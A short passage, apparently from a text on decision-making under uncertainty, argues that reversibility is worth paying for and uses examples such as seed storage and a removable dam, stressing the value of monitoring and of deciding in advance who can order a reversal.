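Reversibility is worth paying for when delay is expensive and a modest sum greatly reduces the loss. A council can store seed from the wood before felling it. A department that computerises its offices can keep some clerks who know the old system, and a planning authority can make a mining company deposit the cost of restoring the land before it digs. In the table, the removable dam is the best choice when delay costs 50, but the worst when the council never learns the truth in time, because it has paid for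 a way to reverse the decision that it won't know to use. The council should therefore spend some of the money on monitoring and decide in advance who has the authority to order the removal.
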